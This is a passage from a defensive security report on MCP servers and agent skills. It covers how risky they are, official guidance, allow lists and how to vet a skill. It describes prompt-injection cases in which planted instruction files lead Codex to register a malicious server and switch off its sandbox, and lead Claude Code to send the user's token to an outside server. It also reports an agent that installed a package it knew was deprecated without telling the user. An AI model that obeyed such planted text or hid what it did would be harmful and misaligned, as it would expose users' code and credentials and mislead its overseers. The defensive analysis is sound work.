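The share of listings that are malicious or vulnerable doesn't equal an organisation's risk, because staff don't install skills at random and installations are very uneven. That share can overstate the risk if few people install the malicious skills, or understate it if one of them is widely used. Of the 62,219 Skills.sh skills with scan results that Holzbauer and colleagues examined, 755 had more than 1,000 installs. Half of the servers in Kraishan's census had at most one GitHub star, which users give to projects they like.

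Popular items might be safer, but the evidence is mixed. Snyk's scanner raised no critical alarms about the 100 most used skills on Skills.sh, but this is partly because Snyk had tuned it to avoid false alarms on widely used skills. Holzbauer and colleagues found that 16% of the skills with more than 1,000 installs had been flagged by at least one scanner, not much below the 19% for all skills. In Kraishan's census, the number of stars had almost no relation to the number of problems, though the most popular tenth of servers had the lowest rate of high-severity findings, 7.5%. Publishers can also inflate download counts, so a high count may be part of an attack.

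The risk also depends on what kind of skill the operator is looking for. Of the 335 ClawHavoc skills in Koi's first audit, a third posed as cryptocurrency tools and 17 as Google Workspace connectors. At the beginning of February, someone at the example firm looking for an invoice reader was in less danger than a colleague looking for a wallet tracker, though malicious PDF tools had appeared by the middle of the month.

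The number of people who install skills can matter more than the exact rate of malicious ones. If each of the firm's 200 employees picked one skill at random from a marketplace where 0.16% were malicious, the lowest rate in the table, the chance that at least one employee installed a malicious skill would be about 27%. At ClawHub's early February rate, it would be nearly certain. If one person instead chose a single skill for the whole firm, the chance at the lower rate would be 0.16%, even if nobody checked the skill first.

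## What do security agencies and standards bodies ask for?

The main public guidance consistently advises operators to approve servers and skills before anyone uses them, give them only the access they need, isolate them and log what they do. It includes much less advice on how to check a skill before installing it, and none of the guidance is legally binding.

### The joint guidance on AI agents

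The broadest document is *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*, which appeared in early May 2026. The Australian Signals Directorate's Australian Cyber Security Centre (ASD's ACSC) wrote it with the US NSA and Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, and the national cyber security centres of Canada, New Zealand and the UK. It covers AI agents in general and mentions neither MCP nor skills, but its advice on third-party components applies to both.

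The agencies recommend checking that every outside component comes from a trusted source and is up to date. They advise organisations to keep a trusted registry of these components, restrict their agents to an "approved allow list of tools and versions", and verify that list regularly. Because the list names versions, a new release of the support-ticket server needs its own approval. The agencies also use the term "trusted registry" for a separate list of the agents themselves, and recommend refusing access to any agent or key missing from it.

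The advice on components is in a chapter mainly for developers and vendors, which operators "may want to reference" when they choose a product. That makes sense for a firm that buys a finished agent, but the example firm added two servers and a skill itself, so it has to do the developer's checks.

One scenario in the guidance resembles the firm's situation. An organisation's agent sorts support tickets and looks up customer accounts. The organisation adds a third-party scheduling component without properly reviewing its privileges, and an attacker compromises the component. Because the agent still relies on permissions it checked at start-up, the attacker can use sensitive account functions and then move on to the agents that handle billing and refunds. The agencies therefore recommend checking authorisation at every request.

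The agencies' most restrictive advice is that organisations should "only use agentic AI for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks". The example firm's agent already goes against this advice, because it reads customers' tickets and private code. But the agencies are inconsistent on this point. Their conclusion recommends "beginning with" low-risk tasks, and elsewhere they recommend human approval for high-stakes actions, which an agent limited to low-risk tasks would never take. The advice works better as a starting point than as a permanent limit. The firm could begin with an agent that only reads invoices, and connect GitHub once its controls have worked for a while.

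### The NSA's nine recommendations

The NSA's information sheet, also from May 2026, is specifically about MCP. It makes nine recommendations:

1. Choose MCP projects that someone still maintains, and audit their code.
2. Separate tools and data by sensitivity, and filter outgoing connections.
3. Check the parameters of every call.
4. Sandbox tools and restrict their permissions.
5. Sign and verify MCP messages.
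6. Treat the output of every tool as untrusted, and inspect it before passing it on.
7. Log every call with its exact parameters and the identities involved.
8. Keep an inventory of servers and tools, and patch known flaws.
9. Scan the local network for insecure or unauthorised servers.

The example firm could do most of this without its suppliers' help. But the network scan would probably miss some of its servers, because local servers usually exchange messages directly with a client on the same machine and so don't show up on the network. To find an unapproved local server, the firm would have to check the laptops.

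The NSA based its sheet on the November 2025 MCP specification. The July 2026 version removed sessions, so the sheet's advice on protecting them is partly out of date. The NSA warns that gateways that can inspect MCP traffic are still immature, and advises caution in using them with sensitive data.

### The MCP project's own guidance

*Security Best Practices*, from the Model Context Protocol project, is mostly for people who build clients and servers. If a client lets users add a local server with one click, it MUST first show the exact command it will run and get the user's approval. The document only recommends (SHOULD) running that server in a sandbox, so a client can meet every requirement and still start the server with all of the user's rights.

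Under other rules in the guidance, a server MUST NOT accept a token issued for a different service. It is also not allowed to treat the identifiers it returns to keep information between calls as proof of who is calling. An operator can't enforce these rules on someone else's server, but it can ask the supplier whether the product follows them. The guidance doesn't cover tool poisoning or how to vet a server.

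### CoSAI, OWASP and CIS

The Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI) is an industry group whose contributors include staff of Google, IBM and Anthropic. It published its white paper, *Model Context Protocol (MCP) Security* (2026), on 27 January, according to *Coalition for Secure AI Releases Extensive Taxonomy for Model Context Protocol Security* (2026), a press release from OASIS Open, the consortium that hosts the group. The paper has the most demanding list of all. It says organisations "must" verify signed code before installing any server, use private package repositories with scanning and approval, and keep an allow list backed by documented security reviews.

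They must also run servers and clients in trusted execution environments, which are areas of a processor that even the machine's administrator can't read. Mainly data-centre hardware has these areas, so the example firm couldn't use one for a server on a staff laptop. One of the four leaders of the group that produced the paper came from Intel, which sells such processors.

OWASP, a non-profit known for its lists of software security risks, now has one for MCP and one for agent skills. The *MCP Top 10* was still in beta in late November 2026. Its risks range from exposed tokens to "shadow" servers, which employees set up without approval. The *Agentic Skills Top 10* (2026) reached version 0.5 in June and is the only document in the table below devoted to skills. It recommends an approval process for every installation and an inventory that records each skill's version, hash, installer and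 last scan.

The OWASP GenAI Security Project's *A Practical Guide for Securely Using Third-Party MCP Servers 1.0* (2025) covers finding servers safely, sandboxing clients, least privilege and human oversight. SC Media's *MCP servers emerge as new supply chain risk as real attacks accelerate* summarises the guide's principles as understanding what a server may do, restricting and validating its behaviour, and monitoring it while it runs.

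The Center for Internet Security (CIS), a US non-profit, maintains a widely used set of general security controls. In April 2026 it published the *Model Context Protocol (MCP) Companion Guide*, which applies those controls to MCP. Its partners on the guide were Astrix Security and Cequence Security, which both sell security products.

### The measures compared

The table compares five documents. "None" means that the document has no recommendation of that kind for operators or their software.

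| Measure | Joint guidance | NSA | MCP project | CoSAI | OWASP on skills |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Allow list | Tools and versions | Internal registry of servers | None | Servers, with documented reviews | Skills, or an internal copy of approved ones |
| Vetting | Trusted source, up to date | Strictest available code audit | None | Signature check, scan and review | Review, scan and test run |
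| Pinning | Approved versions | None, but an inventory of versions | None | By hash | By hash, with human approval of updates |
| Least privilege | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, with separate credentials for each skill |
| Sandbox | Isolation where possible | Every tool | SHOULD, for local servers | Any server that touches the host machine | By default |
| Human approval | High-impact actions | None | Adding a local server with one click | Prompts that users can't switch off | Installations and updates |
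| Logging | Prompts, tool calls and decisions | Calls with exact parameters | A few specific events | Calls, parameters and the prompt behind them | All actions of a skill |
| Signing | Commands and instructions | Messages | None | Server code | Skills |
| New tools at run time | Only if on the allow list | Only with checks on origin or authorisation | None | Only from approved servers | No live reloading of skills in production |
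| Low-risk tasks only | Yes | None | None | None | None |

Least privilege is the only measure that all five recommend with little qualification. All five also recommend some form of isolation, though the MCP project leaves it optional. Three explicitly call for an allow list, and the NSA's internal registry is close to one.

### Where the advice conflicts

Signing appears in four columns, but each document applies it to something different. A signature shows who produced a file or message and that nobody has altered it since. It doesn't show that the content is safe, because the author of a malicious invoice skill can sign it too. Signing messages mainly protects against tampering between client and server, and none of the attacks described earlier in this report relied on such tampering. MCP doesn't define message signatures, so the software at both ends would have to add them. The NSA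 writes partly for national security systems, where message signing may be worth the effort, but it is a low priority for a firm of 200 people.

Signed skills would be more useful, since a signature could reveal tampering. OWASP recommends refusing unsigned skills, but it also notes that ClawHub had no code signing, and it proposes a new skill format that includes a signature. An operator who followed this advice strictly today would probably have to refuse most public skills.

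The documents also differ on dynamic tool discovery, where an agent picks up new tools while running. Suppose the ticket server starts offering a tool that deletes tickets. The MCP project's security guidance has no rule against the agent using it at once. The NSA would accept it after a check on its origin or authorisation, but the tool would pass a check on origin alone because it comes from a server the firm already trusts. Only the rule in CIS's *Securing the Integration Protocol* would reliably stop the tool, because it has an operator record what each server offers and block anything new until someone approves it.

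The guidance also conflicts on logs. The NSA wants the exact parameters of every call recorded, while CIS recommends recording identifiers and leaving out sensitive content. The example firm's full logs would contain customers' messages, so the logs would need protecting too. Without the parameters, though, an investigator couldn't tell whether a reply to a customer had contained private code.

### How to vet a skill

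An employee approving the invoice skill at the example firm would get little help from these documents. The joint guidance would have the employee check that the source is trusted, but it doesn't explain what makes a source trustworthy. The NSA recommends that organisations with a code audit process apply it at its strictest level. Many small firms have no such process, and a code audit isn't designed to judge written instructions to an agent. CoSAI requires a documented security review of each server but doesn't say what the reviewer should examine.

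OWASP comes closest, with a short outline for analysing skills already suspected of being malicious:

1. Read SKILL.md for suspicious instructions, look for disguised code and check any signature against known publishers' keys.
2. Run the skill in a sandbox and watch which files, network addresses and processes it uses.
3. Check whether it has changed the agent's memory or identity files.

The outline doesn't cover how long to run the test, who should do it or which results should lead the reviewer to reject a skill. For example, if the invoice script contacted an outside address, the reviewer would have to decide whether that was a normal part of reading a PDF. OWASP warns that some skills appear harmless in tests and become harmful only for a certain user or after a certain date, so a clean test doesn't prove that a skill is safe.

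### Is any of this a minimum?

An operator with little time needs to know what to do first, but the joint guidance doesn't rank its more than 100 recommended practices, and the NSA doesn't rank its nine. OWASP rates two of its ten skill risks as critical, four as high and four as medium. Those ratings don't show which remedies to start with, because a severe risk may have no easy or effective one. OWASP rates lack of governance as only medium, for example, although the inventory and approval process listed under it would help against several of the more severe risks.

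According to FlowHunt's *MCP Security Checklist*, a vendor's blog post, OWASP's February 2026 guide for MCP server developers ends with an "MCP Security Minimum Bar" of controls to have in place before a server goes into production. Cyber Compliance Watch reports that the guide's requirements include standard authentication, isolated sessions and a ban on passing tokens through to other services. The example firm hasn't built a server, so it could use the minimum bar only to question its suppliers.

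CIS comes closest to setting a minimum that fits an organisation's size. Its *Artificial Intelligence and Large Language Models Companion Guide* describes the general controls as a "prioritized set of defensive actions". According to Astrix Security's *Securing LLMs, AI Agents, and MCP*, the companion guides use CIS's Implementation Groups throughout so that teams can match the work to their risk and maturity. The groups are three tiers of safeguards, and the first is a basic set for any organisation. CIS also published a spreadsheet in July 2026 for tracking the safeguards across models, agents and MCP (CIS, 2026).

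None of the five documents in the table reports a test of how much its measures reduce successful attacks. Their evidence is mostly incidents and demonstrations, which show that a danger is real but not which defence works best. CoSAI cites a flaw in Asana's MCP server that mixed data between organisations and affected up to 1,000 of them. It also cites a demonstration in which text in a support ticket got a coding agent to expose private database tables. Some measurements were available, such as Maloyan and Namiot's test of blocking data flow between servers. The NSA cites their paper for gaps in how MCP handles tokens, not for this test.

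Some of the evidence in the skills list is also wrong. OWASP writes that all the malicious skills in Snyk's research combined harmful code with harmful instructions, but Snyk's figure was 91%. OWASP gives 13.4% as the share of skills with critical issues that simple pattern matching missed, but in Snyk's study 13.4% was the share of all skills with a critical alert. OWASP also credits Nvidia's skill scanner with finding vulnerabilities in 26.1% of skills and likely malicious intent in 5.2%, the same figures that Liu, Wang and colleagues reported from their own survey. The recommendations may still be sound, but these numbers don't support them.

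"Must" has no legal force in any of these documents. The agencies describe the joint guidance as general material and not legal advice, and CoSAI leaves legal compliance out of its scope. A product that breaks a MUST in the Model Context Protocol project's rules doesn't conform to the standard. A customer can make any of these measures binding by writing it into a contract. Existing laws still apply, such as data protection rules that require a firm to secure its customers' personal data.

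### Do agents need a new security framework?

The joint guidance argues that organisations should manage AI systems within their existing security frameworks, because these systems run on ordinary software, hardware and networks and face many of the same threats as other systems. An operator that does this can reuse its procedures for access, monitoring and incident response, and avoids a separate AI programme that is disconnected from its other security work. CoSAI's count of threats supports this view. Of the 34 it classifies, 19 are conventional, eight are known threats that take a different form in MCP, and only seven are specific to MCP.

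Yet CoSAI argues for "a fundamentally different threat model" because existing frameworks assume components follow predefined logic, while MCP lets a language model, which text can influence, make decisions that affect security. The NSA similarly writes in its MCP sheet, published within weeks of co-writing the joint guidance, that established defences don't adequately address the risks of agents. OWASP adds that the tools companies use to track installed software have no category for skills.

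CIS takes a position in between, keeping its existing controls and adapting them to AI. That fits the attacks described earlier, because ordinary software security already has defences against malicious code and bugs in legitimate servers, but weaker ones against a support ticket containing instructions for the firm's agent to copy private code into a reply. In that case the employee is genuine, the token is valid and both servers are approved, so a check on identity and permissions would let the call through.

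The firm can therefore put its servers and its skill through the same inventory and approval process as its other software, but reviewers also need to read tool definitions and SKILL.md files as carefully as they read code. The firm also needs limits that hold even when the model follows malicious instructions. The principle behind these limits, according to CIS, is that a model's request does not authorise a call, so the server or a gateway has to decide whether to allow it.

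## How does an allow list of tools work, and what does it stop?

An allow list specifies the servers and skills an agent may use, and the agent's software or a gateway blocks everything else. It can stop an employee from connecting a fake ticket server or the agent from adding a server by itself. It does not protect against an approved server that turns harmful. To set one up, an operator needs an inventory, an owner for each entry, a default setting that blocks anything unlisted, and a way for staff to request additions.

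A deny list, which blocks named servers and permits the rest, is a poor substitute for an allow list. During ClawHavoc, hundreds of malicious skills appeared within days, faster than anyone could have listed them.

### Finding what staff already use

The inventory comes first, because a firm that starts by blocking will break tools people depend on without knowing which ones. The firm should expect to find servers it didn't know about. Anthropic tells administrators that, by default, anyone who runs Claude Code can connect any server they like. *How to Vet an MCP Server Before You Install It* (Darinor, 2026) cites a finding by Clutch Security, a vendor, that 86% of MCP servers run locally on developers' machines. *An MCP Server Walks Into a Bar. It Orders on Your Tab* (Burke, 2026) reports that unapproved servers turn up in nearly every customer trial. Burke's employer sells a remedy, so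 this is an anecdote from an interested party, but the default settings make it believable.

Ordinary inventory tools tend to miss these servers. *AI coding agents are installing MCP servers that will never be patched* (Zorz, 2026) explains why, using research by the security vendor Glow. Many local servers start through `npx`, a command that fetches and runs a JavaScript package. The software inventory never registers an application, and a scanner that reads a project's dependency list finds no entry. Endpoint protection records a trusted program installing a public package, which is routine on a developer's laptop.

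The search therefore has to cover the places where agents keep their own settings:

- the configuration files of every agent product, both in the user's home folder and in individual projects;
- skill folders, which a search for files named SKILL.md will find;
- installed plugins;
- connectors attached to an employee's account with the AI vendor, which the agent fetches when it starts.

A firm of 200 people probably has device-management software for updating its laptops, and it can use the same software to collect these files. The files only show what somebody once installed, so the firm can check usage logs to see what people still use. Claude Code can export a record of the servers and tools that staff call, provided an administrator turns on the setting that includes server and tool names.

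Each item then needs a named owner who can say what it is for, is told about reported flaws, and decides whether to keep it. The IT department is often the wrong choice because it can't tell, for example, whether the finance team still needs an invoice reader. If nobody will own an item, the firm should remove it.

### What an entry has to identify

An allow list entry should record the publisher, the source address or launch command, the version, and the individual tools the agent may call. The server's name is the weakest identifier. In Claude Code, the user types this name when adding a server, so anyone can label any program `github`. Anthropic's guide warns that matching on a name is "not a security control", and GitHub's *MCP allowlists in enterprise managed settings* (2026) gives the same warning about the Copilot coding assistant.

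Two servers can also share a name without anyone intending to deceive. "The GitHub server" could mean the one GitHub maintains or an older reference server from Anthropic, now archived. An allow list that contained only the name `github` would admit both.

Claude Code and Copilot can instead match a remote server by its address and a local one by its exact launch command, including arguments. In Claude Code, once the list contains at least one address, every remote server must match a listed address, and a permitted name is no longer enough. Commands work the same way for local servers. Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, enables a server only if both its name and its identity match an approved entry, according to OpenAI's *Managed configuration*. The sample entries in *Codex CLI Enterprise Managed Configuration* (2026) use a command or an address as the identity.

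Even an exact command can match the wrong program. The entry `node server.js` matches any file of that name in any folder, so the entry should give the full path. The program should also be stored where neither staff nor their agents can change it. Claude Code ignores environment variables when it compares commands, although some of them change what the program loads at startup. An administrator can control these variables by including them in a central definition of the whole server. Wildcards are dangerous in address entries. In Claude Code, an asterisk in the hostname allows every port on every host that matches the pattern.

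A launch command that includes a version number matches only that version, while one without may fetch the publisher's latest release. Some products can't distinguish between versions. For example, Amp's *MCP Registry Allowlist* explains that Amp, a coding agent, approves a local server by package name, whatever the version. A remote server's address usually doesn't show which version of the program is running behind it. A version number is only a label the publisher assigns, so ensuring that the installed files are the ones someone reviewed requires a hash.

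An allow list entry that identifies a server by its address or command still matches when the server adds a tool, so it can't control tools individually. To permit tools one by one, the operator needs separate permission rules in the agent product, or a gateway. Each rule has to name both the server and the tool, because two servers can each offer a tool called `search`.

### Where to enforce the list

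An operator can enforce the list in the agent product's centrally managed settings, through a private registry, or at a gateway.

Managed settings are the best place to start, because they act on the program that would otherwise load the server. If an administrator installs a `managed-mcp.json` file on a laptop, Claude Code loads only the servers in that file, apart from a few kinds that the administrator can permit separately. Users can't add others, even through a plugin. A looser option is an allow list that filters the servers users add themselves. Unless the administrator also sets `allowManagedMcpServersOnly`, Claude Code merges this list with each user's own, so an employee can widen it. If the administrator sets no allow list, Claude Code accepts every server that no deny list blocks.

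Settings distributed from Anthropic's servers apply equally to every user in an organisation, and only the organisation's owners can change them. The `managed-mcp.json` file has to go out through device management, but the organisation can send a different one to each group. Finance staff at the example firm don't need the GitHub server, so their file can leave it out.

Anthropic suggests listing the servers on a managed laptop to confirm that only approved ones appear, and trying to add an invented server, which Claude Code should reject before it contacts anything. Both checks take a minute and catch the most common failure, a file in the wrong place.

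Copilot's managed settings work in much the same way. If a configuration is malformed or Copilot can't verify it, Copilot blocks the server. In August 2026 GitHub enforced these lists in the Copilot app, the command-line version and the editor VS Code, but not in other editors. Cline, another coding agent, has its own controls for limiting local servers and blocking personal remote ones. A firm therefore has to maintain a separate list for each agent product its staff use, or limit them to one product.

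A private registry is better for listing approved servers than for blocking others. GitHub's *MCP server usage in your company* compares registries with managed settings and recommends managed settings, because a registry matches only a server's name or ID and users can get round it by editing a configuration file. GitHub's *MCP private registry enforcement* adds that the feature, still in preview, can't strictly prevent the installation of unlisted servers. Amp's version is stricter. A machine that can't reach the registry blocks every server it would otherwise start, which is safe but means that a registry outage stops everyone's tools.

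An organisation can also combine the two methods. Microsoft's *Model Context Protocol (MCP) servers, registries, and allow lists* describes the registry as the authoritative record of available servers and the allow list as the policy restricting their use. JFrog's *Enforce MCP Usage in Claude Code with Managed Settings* documents a commercial product that combines them. An administrator approves servers in JFrog's catalogue and copies the resulting list into Claude Code's settings. The example firm has only two servers to list, so it can use a page on its internal wiki instead of a registry.

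A gateway can control individual calls, which the other two mostly can't. For example, it can let the agent search tickets but not delete them. But it controls only the traffic that passes through it, which normally excludes local servers, so if Clutch's 86% figure is even roughly right, a gateway alone would miss most servers. The firm could move the ticket server to a company machine behind the gateway. It would also have to block direct connections from laptops to other servers, or an agent could bypass the gateway.

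| Point of enforcement | What it can match | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Managed settings in the agent product | Address, launch command, name | Other agent products; some built-in servers; programs the agent runs directly from the command line; a changed program behind the same command or address |
| Private registry | Often only a name, ID or package name | Servers that a user adds by editing a configuration file, in products with weak enforcement; usually, new tools on an approved server |
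| Gateway | Server, user, tool and the contents of each call | Local servers on the laptop; direct connections; scripts inside skills |

An allow list of MCP servers doesn't cover skills, no matter where the operator enforces it, because the agent can load a skill without connecting to anything.

### When the agent adds a server itself

So far the person to restrain has been an employee. Two reports from autumn 2026 show agents choosing or registering servers themselves.

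The first concerns abandoned software. Researchers at Glow Labs read transcripts of real coding sessions and found agents installing or suggesting MCP servers that their makers had withdrawn, a pattern they named MCPhantom. In one case, an agent asked to set up a GitHub server chose Anthropic's archived one instead of GitHub's own. They saw this pattern in Claude Code, Cursor and Codex, with models from Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI.

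Glow Labs looked only at sessions in which a withdrawn server came up. In 98% of them, the agent appears to have supplied the package name from its training data, and in the other 2%, the user had asked for the old package. These figures do not measure how often agents use withdrawn packages. These packages had more than 17.3 million downloads after July 2025, though download counts overstate the number of users.

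Microsoft's *Why AI coding agents keep using deprecated CLIs and SDKs* (2026) attributes the same habit with other developer tools to training data. An old tool may have ten years of tutorials and forum answers while its replacement has six months of them, so a model trained on that text will favour the old one.

The withdrawn servers contain four serious flaws that won't be fixed in their repository, which the maintainers archived in May 2025. Glow Labs knew of no attacks that used the flaws. Telling the agent to look up a package before installing it isn't reliable. In one session the agent did so, found that the package was deprecated, installed it anyway and never told the user. An allow list that matches commands would have blocked the server regardless of the model's knowledge. A list that matches names might well have let it through, since the agent could reasonably have labelled it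 `github`.

The second report involves an attacker. Coding agents read instruction files, often called AGENTS.md, from the folder they start in. In October 2026 Forever Security's *Markdown Is the New Executable* described such a file in a customer's Downloads folder. It looked like engineering notes but told the agent to install a malicious package. The company, which sells monitoring for agents, says it stopped the installation before any code ran. Nobody knows how the file got there. A web page can save a file to Downloads without a click, but David (2026) points out in *AGENTS.md in Downloads* that nobody has shown this happened to the customer.

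Forever Security then gave the file, unchanged, to Codex in an isolated virtual machine. KIberblick's *AGENTS.md im Downloads-Ordner kapert Agenten* (2026) reports that Codex added a new MCP server to its own configuration, whose launch command installed the malicious package. The attack succeeded in more than 90% of attempts. According to David, most of the testing used a harmless stand-in for the malware, and the real package ran once. The configuration file applies to the whole machine, so later Codex sessions in any folder would have loaded the new server.

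These figures come from one vendor, which designed the test itself. Whatever the exact rate, Codex could register a server because it could write to the file that listed the servers.

An allow list in OpenAI's admin-enforced requirements, which users can't override, should have made the new entry useless, because it wouldn't have matched any approved server. The list wouldn't have stopped the whole attack, because Codex also started a second session with approval prompts and the sandbox switched off, and commands run there don't need an MCP server. The same requirements can also lock the approval policy and sandbox mode, so an operator should set those along with the list.

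A separate test on Claude Code used an instruction file written by Forever Security. In about half the attempts, the agent changed a project setting so that its requests, along with the user's login token, went to Forever Security's server. No allow list of MCP servers would have prevented this, because the attack didn't add an MCP server.

An operator can decide which settings an agent can change. This is true even if, as Forever Security argues, OpenAI and Anthropic have nothing to patch because an agent that obeys the instruction file in its folder is working as designed.

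### Keeping the list out of the agent's reach

An agent normally runs with its user's rights, so it can edit any list the user can edit. The list therefore has to be stored where only an administrator can change it. Microsoft's *Manage AI settings in enterprise environments* tells VS Code administrators to deliver the list through managed settings rather than developers' editor settings. Staff who use administrator accounts for daily work lose much of this protection, because their agents may get administrator rights too.

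An organisation can store Copilot's managed settings in its own GitHub repository, where a change takes effect once somebody commits it to the main branch. The example firm's agent can change code through a GitHub server. If an administrator's token covers the settings repository, the administrator's agent could use an allowed tool to rewrite its own allow list. The firm should exclude that repository from every token an agent holds and require a second person to approve changes to it.

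### The example firm's list

The firm's list has three entries. The version numbers, file path and dates are invented.

| Item | Publisher | What must match | Permitted tools | Owner | Next review |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GitHub server | GitHub | GitHub's full server address, over an encrypted connection; no version to match | Read and search code, open pull requests | Head of engineering | June 2027 |
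| Support-ticket server | The named open-source maintainer | `node /opt/agents/tickets/1.4.2/server.js` | Search tickets, reply to a ticket | Head of support | March 2027 |
| Invoice skill | The author's marketplace account | The firm's own copy of version 2.1, checked by hash | None; its script reads one PDF and returns the figures | Head of finance | March 2027 |
| Anything else | Any | Nothing | Refused | IT lead, who receives requests | |

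For the first two entries, managed settings can enforce only the address and the command. Enforcing the "Permitted tools" column requires either permission rules in the agent product or a gateway. Until the firm has one of these, the column only lists the tools the firm intends to allow.

The allow list is harder to enforce for the invoice skill. The firm can store the reviewed copy internally and install it from there, so nobody has a reason to visit the marketplace. Whether the firm can block other skills depends on the product. Claude Code's managed settings include controls on plugins, which are one way to install skills. If a product has no such control, the firm has to regularly compare the skill folders on its laptops with the list and remove any skill that isn't on it. An unlisted skill could then run for days before anyone found it.

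### Requests and reviews

The firm should announce the allow list before switching it on. When Claude Code blocks a server that an employee has already set up, the server can disappear with no message that a policy blocked it. The employee may think the agent is broken and spend an afternoon trying to fix it, or move the work to another program.

A request needs to state only what the tool is for, where it comes from, what data it would handle and who would own it. Whoever decides should answer quickly, even if the answer is no. A slow process may lead people to work outside the list, on a personal laptop or in an agent product the firm doesn't manage, though this is a plausible worry more than a measured effect. The unapproved servers that Burke describes could equally belong to people who never knew they had to ask. Still, the firm can easily set a two-day limit for a first answer and provide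 a spare machine without real data on which staff can try tools while they wait. If requests for one kind of tool keep arriving, the firm can approve a good one in advance.

Every entry should also expire unless its owner renews it, because a publisher can abandon a server while its entry on the list stays the same. For example, an organisation that approved one of Anthropic's reference servers in early 2025 chose a maintained program from a well-known publisher, but by June it was running an abandoned one. At each review, the owner should check whether someone still maintains the item, whether the logs show anyone using it, and whether the permitted tools are still the right ones. The ticket server has an earlier expiry date than the GitHub server because a small open-source project is more likely to lose its maintainer.

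### What an allow list lets through

An allow list restricts which programs an agent can use, but does little to control what those programs do afterwards. Instructions planted in a support ticket can still work, because the agent carries them out with approved servers and permitted tools. The list also wouldn't stop an attacker who takes over GitHub's server or exploits a bug in version 1.4.2 of the ticket server, because both servers are approved.

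Approval can also cover more than the approver intended. The worst flaw Glow Labs found was in a server that lets an agent operate a web browser. Through prompt injection, an attacker could make that server start any program on the machine instead of the browser. The developer had approved web browsing, and the agent's software accepted the attacker's command under the same permission.

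## How should a skill or server be vetted before installation?

Before anyone installs a skill or server, a reviewer should read all of its files, check that everything it does fits its stated purpose, and run it in a sandbox with false credentials. A scanner can help with the reading, but a clean scan isn't enough for approval, because the scanners with the fewest false alarms also miss many malicious skills. For a task as simple as reading invoices, the example firm may find it easier to write its own skill than to vet a stranger's.

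### The procedure

The cheapest checks come first, so that many candidates fail before anyone has to read code.

1. Decide whether the firm needs the tool. Stop if the agent, or a tool the firm has already approved, can do the job.
2. Check who publishes and maintains it. Stop if nobody can identify the publisher, if the account has uploaded many near-identical items, or if reported flaws stay unfixed.
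3. Read every file in the package. Stop if a file tells the agent to hide a step from the user, or contains code or encoded text that the reviewer can't explain.
4. Compare what the description promises with what the instructions and code do. Stop if the tool uses files, credentials or network connections that its purpose doesn't explain.
5. List every outside link, download and dependency. Stop if the tool needs a helper program from an unfamiliar source, or takes instructions from a web page that its publisher can change.
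6. Run the tool in a sandbox with false credentials, and record which files it opens and which addresses it contacts. Stop if it reads credentials it doesn't need or contacts an address that isn't on the list from step 5.

The reviewer doesn't have to prove that the author meant harm. Careless code from an honest author is also a good reason to refuse.

### Before opening the files

The finance team at the example firm should first try the agent without a skill, since many agents can read a PDF that a user gives them. If the agent reads the invoices correctly but returns the figures in a different layout each time, the team has a reason to continue.

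The publisher's other uploads are worth checking. Two accounts published 569 of the 703 malicious ClawHub skills collected for *MalSkillBench*, far more than one honest author is likely to write. A well-known publisher lowers the risk, but Badhe, Chung and Tiwari (2026) warn in *Agent Skill Security* that an attacker can use such a publisher's stolen credentials to push a malicious update.

Popularity is also weak evidence of safety. Li and colleagues describe a malicious campaign that ran throughout July 2026 and reached more than 1.7 million installations before anyone disrupted it. It collected SSH keys and cloud credentials from developers' machines.

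For the support-ticket server, the reviewer should also search public vulnerability databases and check the date of the maintainer's last fix. The reviewer should inspect the package that the laptops will download, because it can differ from the source code on GitHub.

A firm can't inspect the program behind a remote server such as GitHub's, because it runs on the provider's machines. It can only read the tool definitions and try the server with a test account that holds no real data, so the decision depends mostly on how far the firm trusts the provider.

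### Reading every file

A check that reads only SKILL.md can miss malicious skills. In *SkillScreen*, Huang, Quan and colleagues (2026) trained a detector that reads only this file and tested it on 1,500 malicious skills. It missed the same 42 in all five training runs. Several of those had nothing malicious in SKILL.md, and the researchers suggest that the harmful part was in the accompanying code.

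Reading only the code isn't enough either. *The Devil Wears Markdown* (Truong-Le, Bennoui and colleagues, 2026) cites a study of skills that leak credentials, in which 76.3% of cases required reading the text and the code together.

The software company Red Hat (2026) lists the other parts of a Claude Code plugin that need reading. Hooks are commands that can run automatically at the start of every session, before the user types anything. Server settings can connect the agent to an outside program, and the program's owner can change what that program does without changing the plugin. The list also includes scripts, and Anthropic's *Skills for enterprise* rates any script in a skill's folder as a high concern.

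In the instructions themselves, Red Hat recommends looking for the following:

- access to files or settings outside the task, including vague requests to look around for context;
- any route by which data could leave the machine, such as an instruction to report to or synchronise with a remote service;
- forceful wording that puts a step ahead of the user's request or tells the agent not to mention it;
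- any of these in setup notes, examples and other passages that people tend to skim.

As Red Hat acknowledges, a legitimate skill can contain most of these, so the reviewer has to ask whether the skill's purpose explains them. An invoice reader obviously has to open the invoice, but searching the user's other folders needs a good explanation.

### Comparing the promise with the behaviour

The skill format doesn't require authors to declare what their skills access, so the reviewer has to work it out. The reviewer can apply the method in *SkillProbe* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2026) by hand, making one list from the skill's description and another from its files. Each entry names a resource and a kind of access, such as "invoice PDF, read". Anything only on the second list is an undeclared capability.

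The description also suggests which capabilities to expect. For example, Ou and colleagues say that a skill for deploying software may well need network access and the ability to run commands, but a skill for processing documents should not. If the invoice skill contacts any address, its author should explain why.

A reviewer can compare a server's tool definitions with its code in the same way. Guo and colleagues cite a survey of 10,240 MCP servers in which about 13% had undocumented high-risk operations.

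Step 5 would have caught most of the malicious skills known so far. In the *MalSkillBench* collection, 607 of the 703 skills (86.3%) had the user or agent install a fake prerequisite first. A firm that refused every skill needing a helper program from an unfamiliar source would have avoided all 607 without reading any code. But most of them came from a few campaigns, and future attackers may use other methods.

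### The test run

For the test run, the reviewer puts the skill on a disposable machine with a fake invoice, password file and SSH keys. The agent then uses the skill as an employee would, while the machine records file and network activity.

Truong-Le and colleagues automated a similar test. They gave Claude Opus 4.8 up to five minutes to try out each skill in an isolated container and told it to skip dangerous actions and note them down. The container recorded commands, processes, network traffic and file changes. A second set of language models then judged 80 malicious and 60 harmless skills, each time with different evidence.

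| Evidence the models had | Malicious skills caught, of 80 | Harmless skills flagged, of 60 |
|---|---|---|
| The skill's content | 54 | 21 |
| Content and pattern-rule alerts | 28 | 3 |
| Content and test-run record | 63 | 5 |
| All of these | 68 | 5 |

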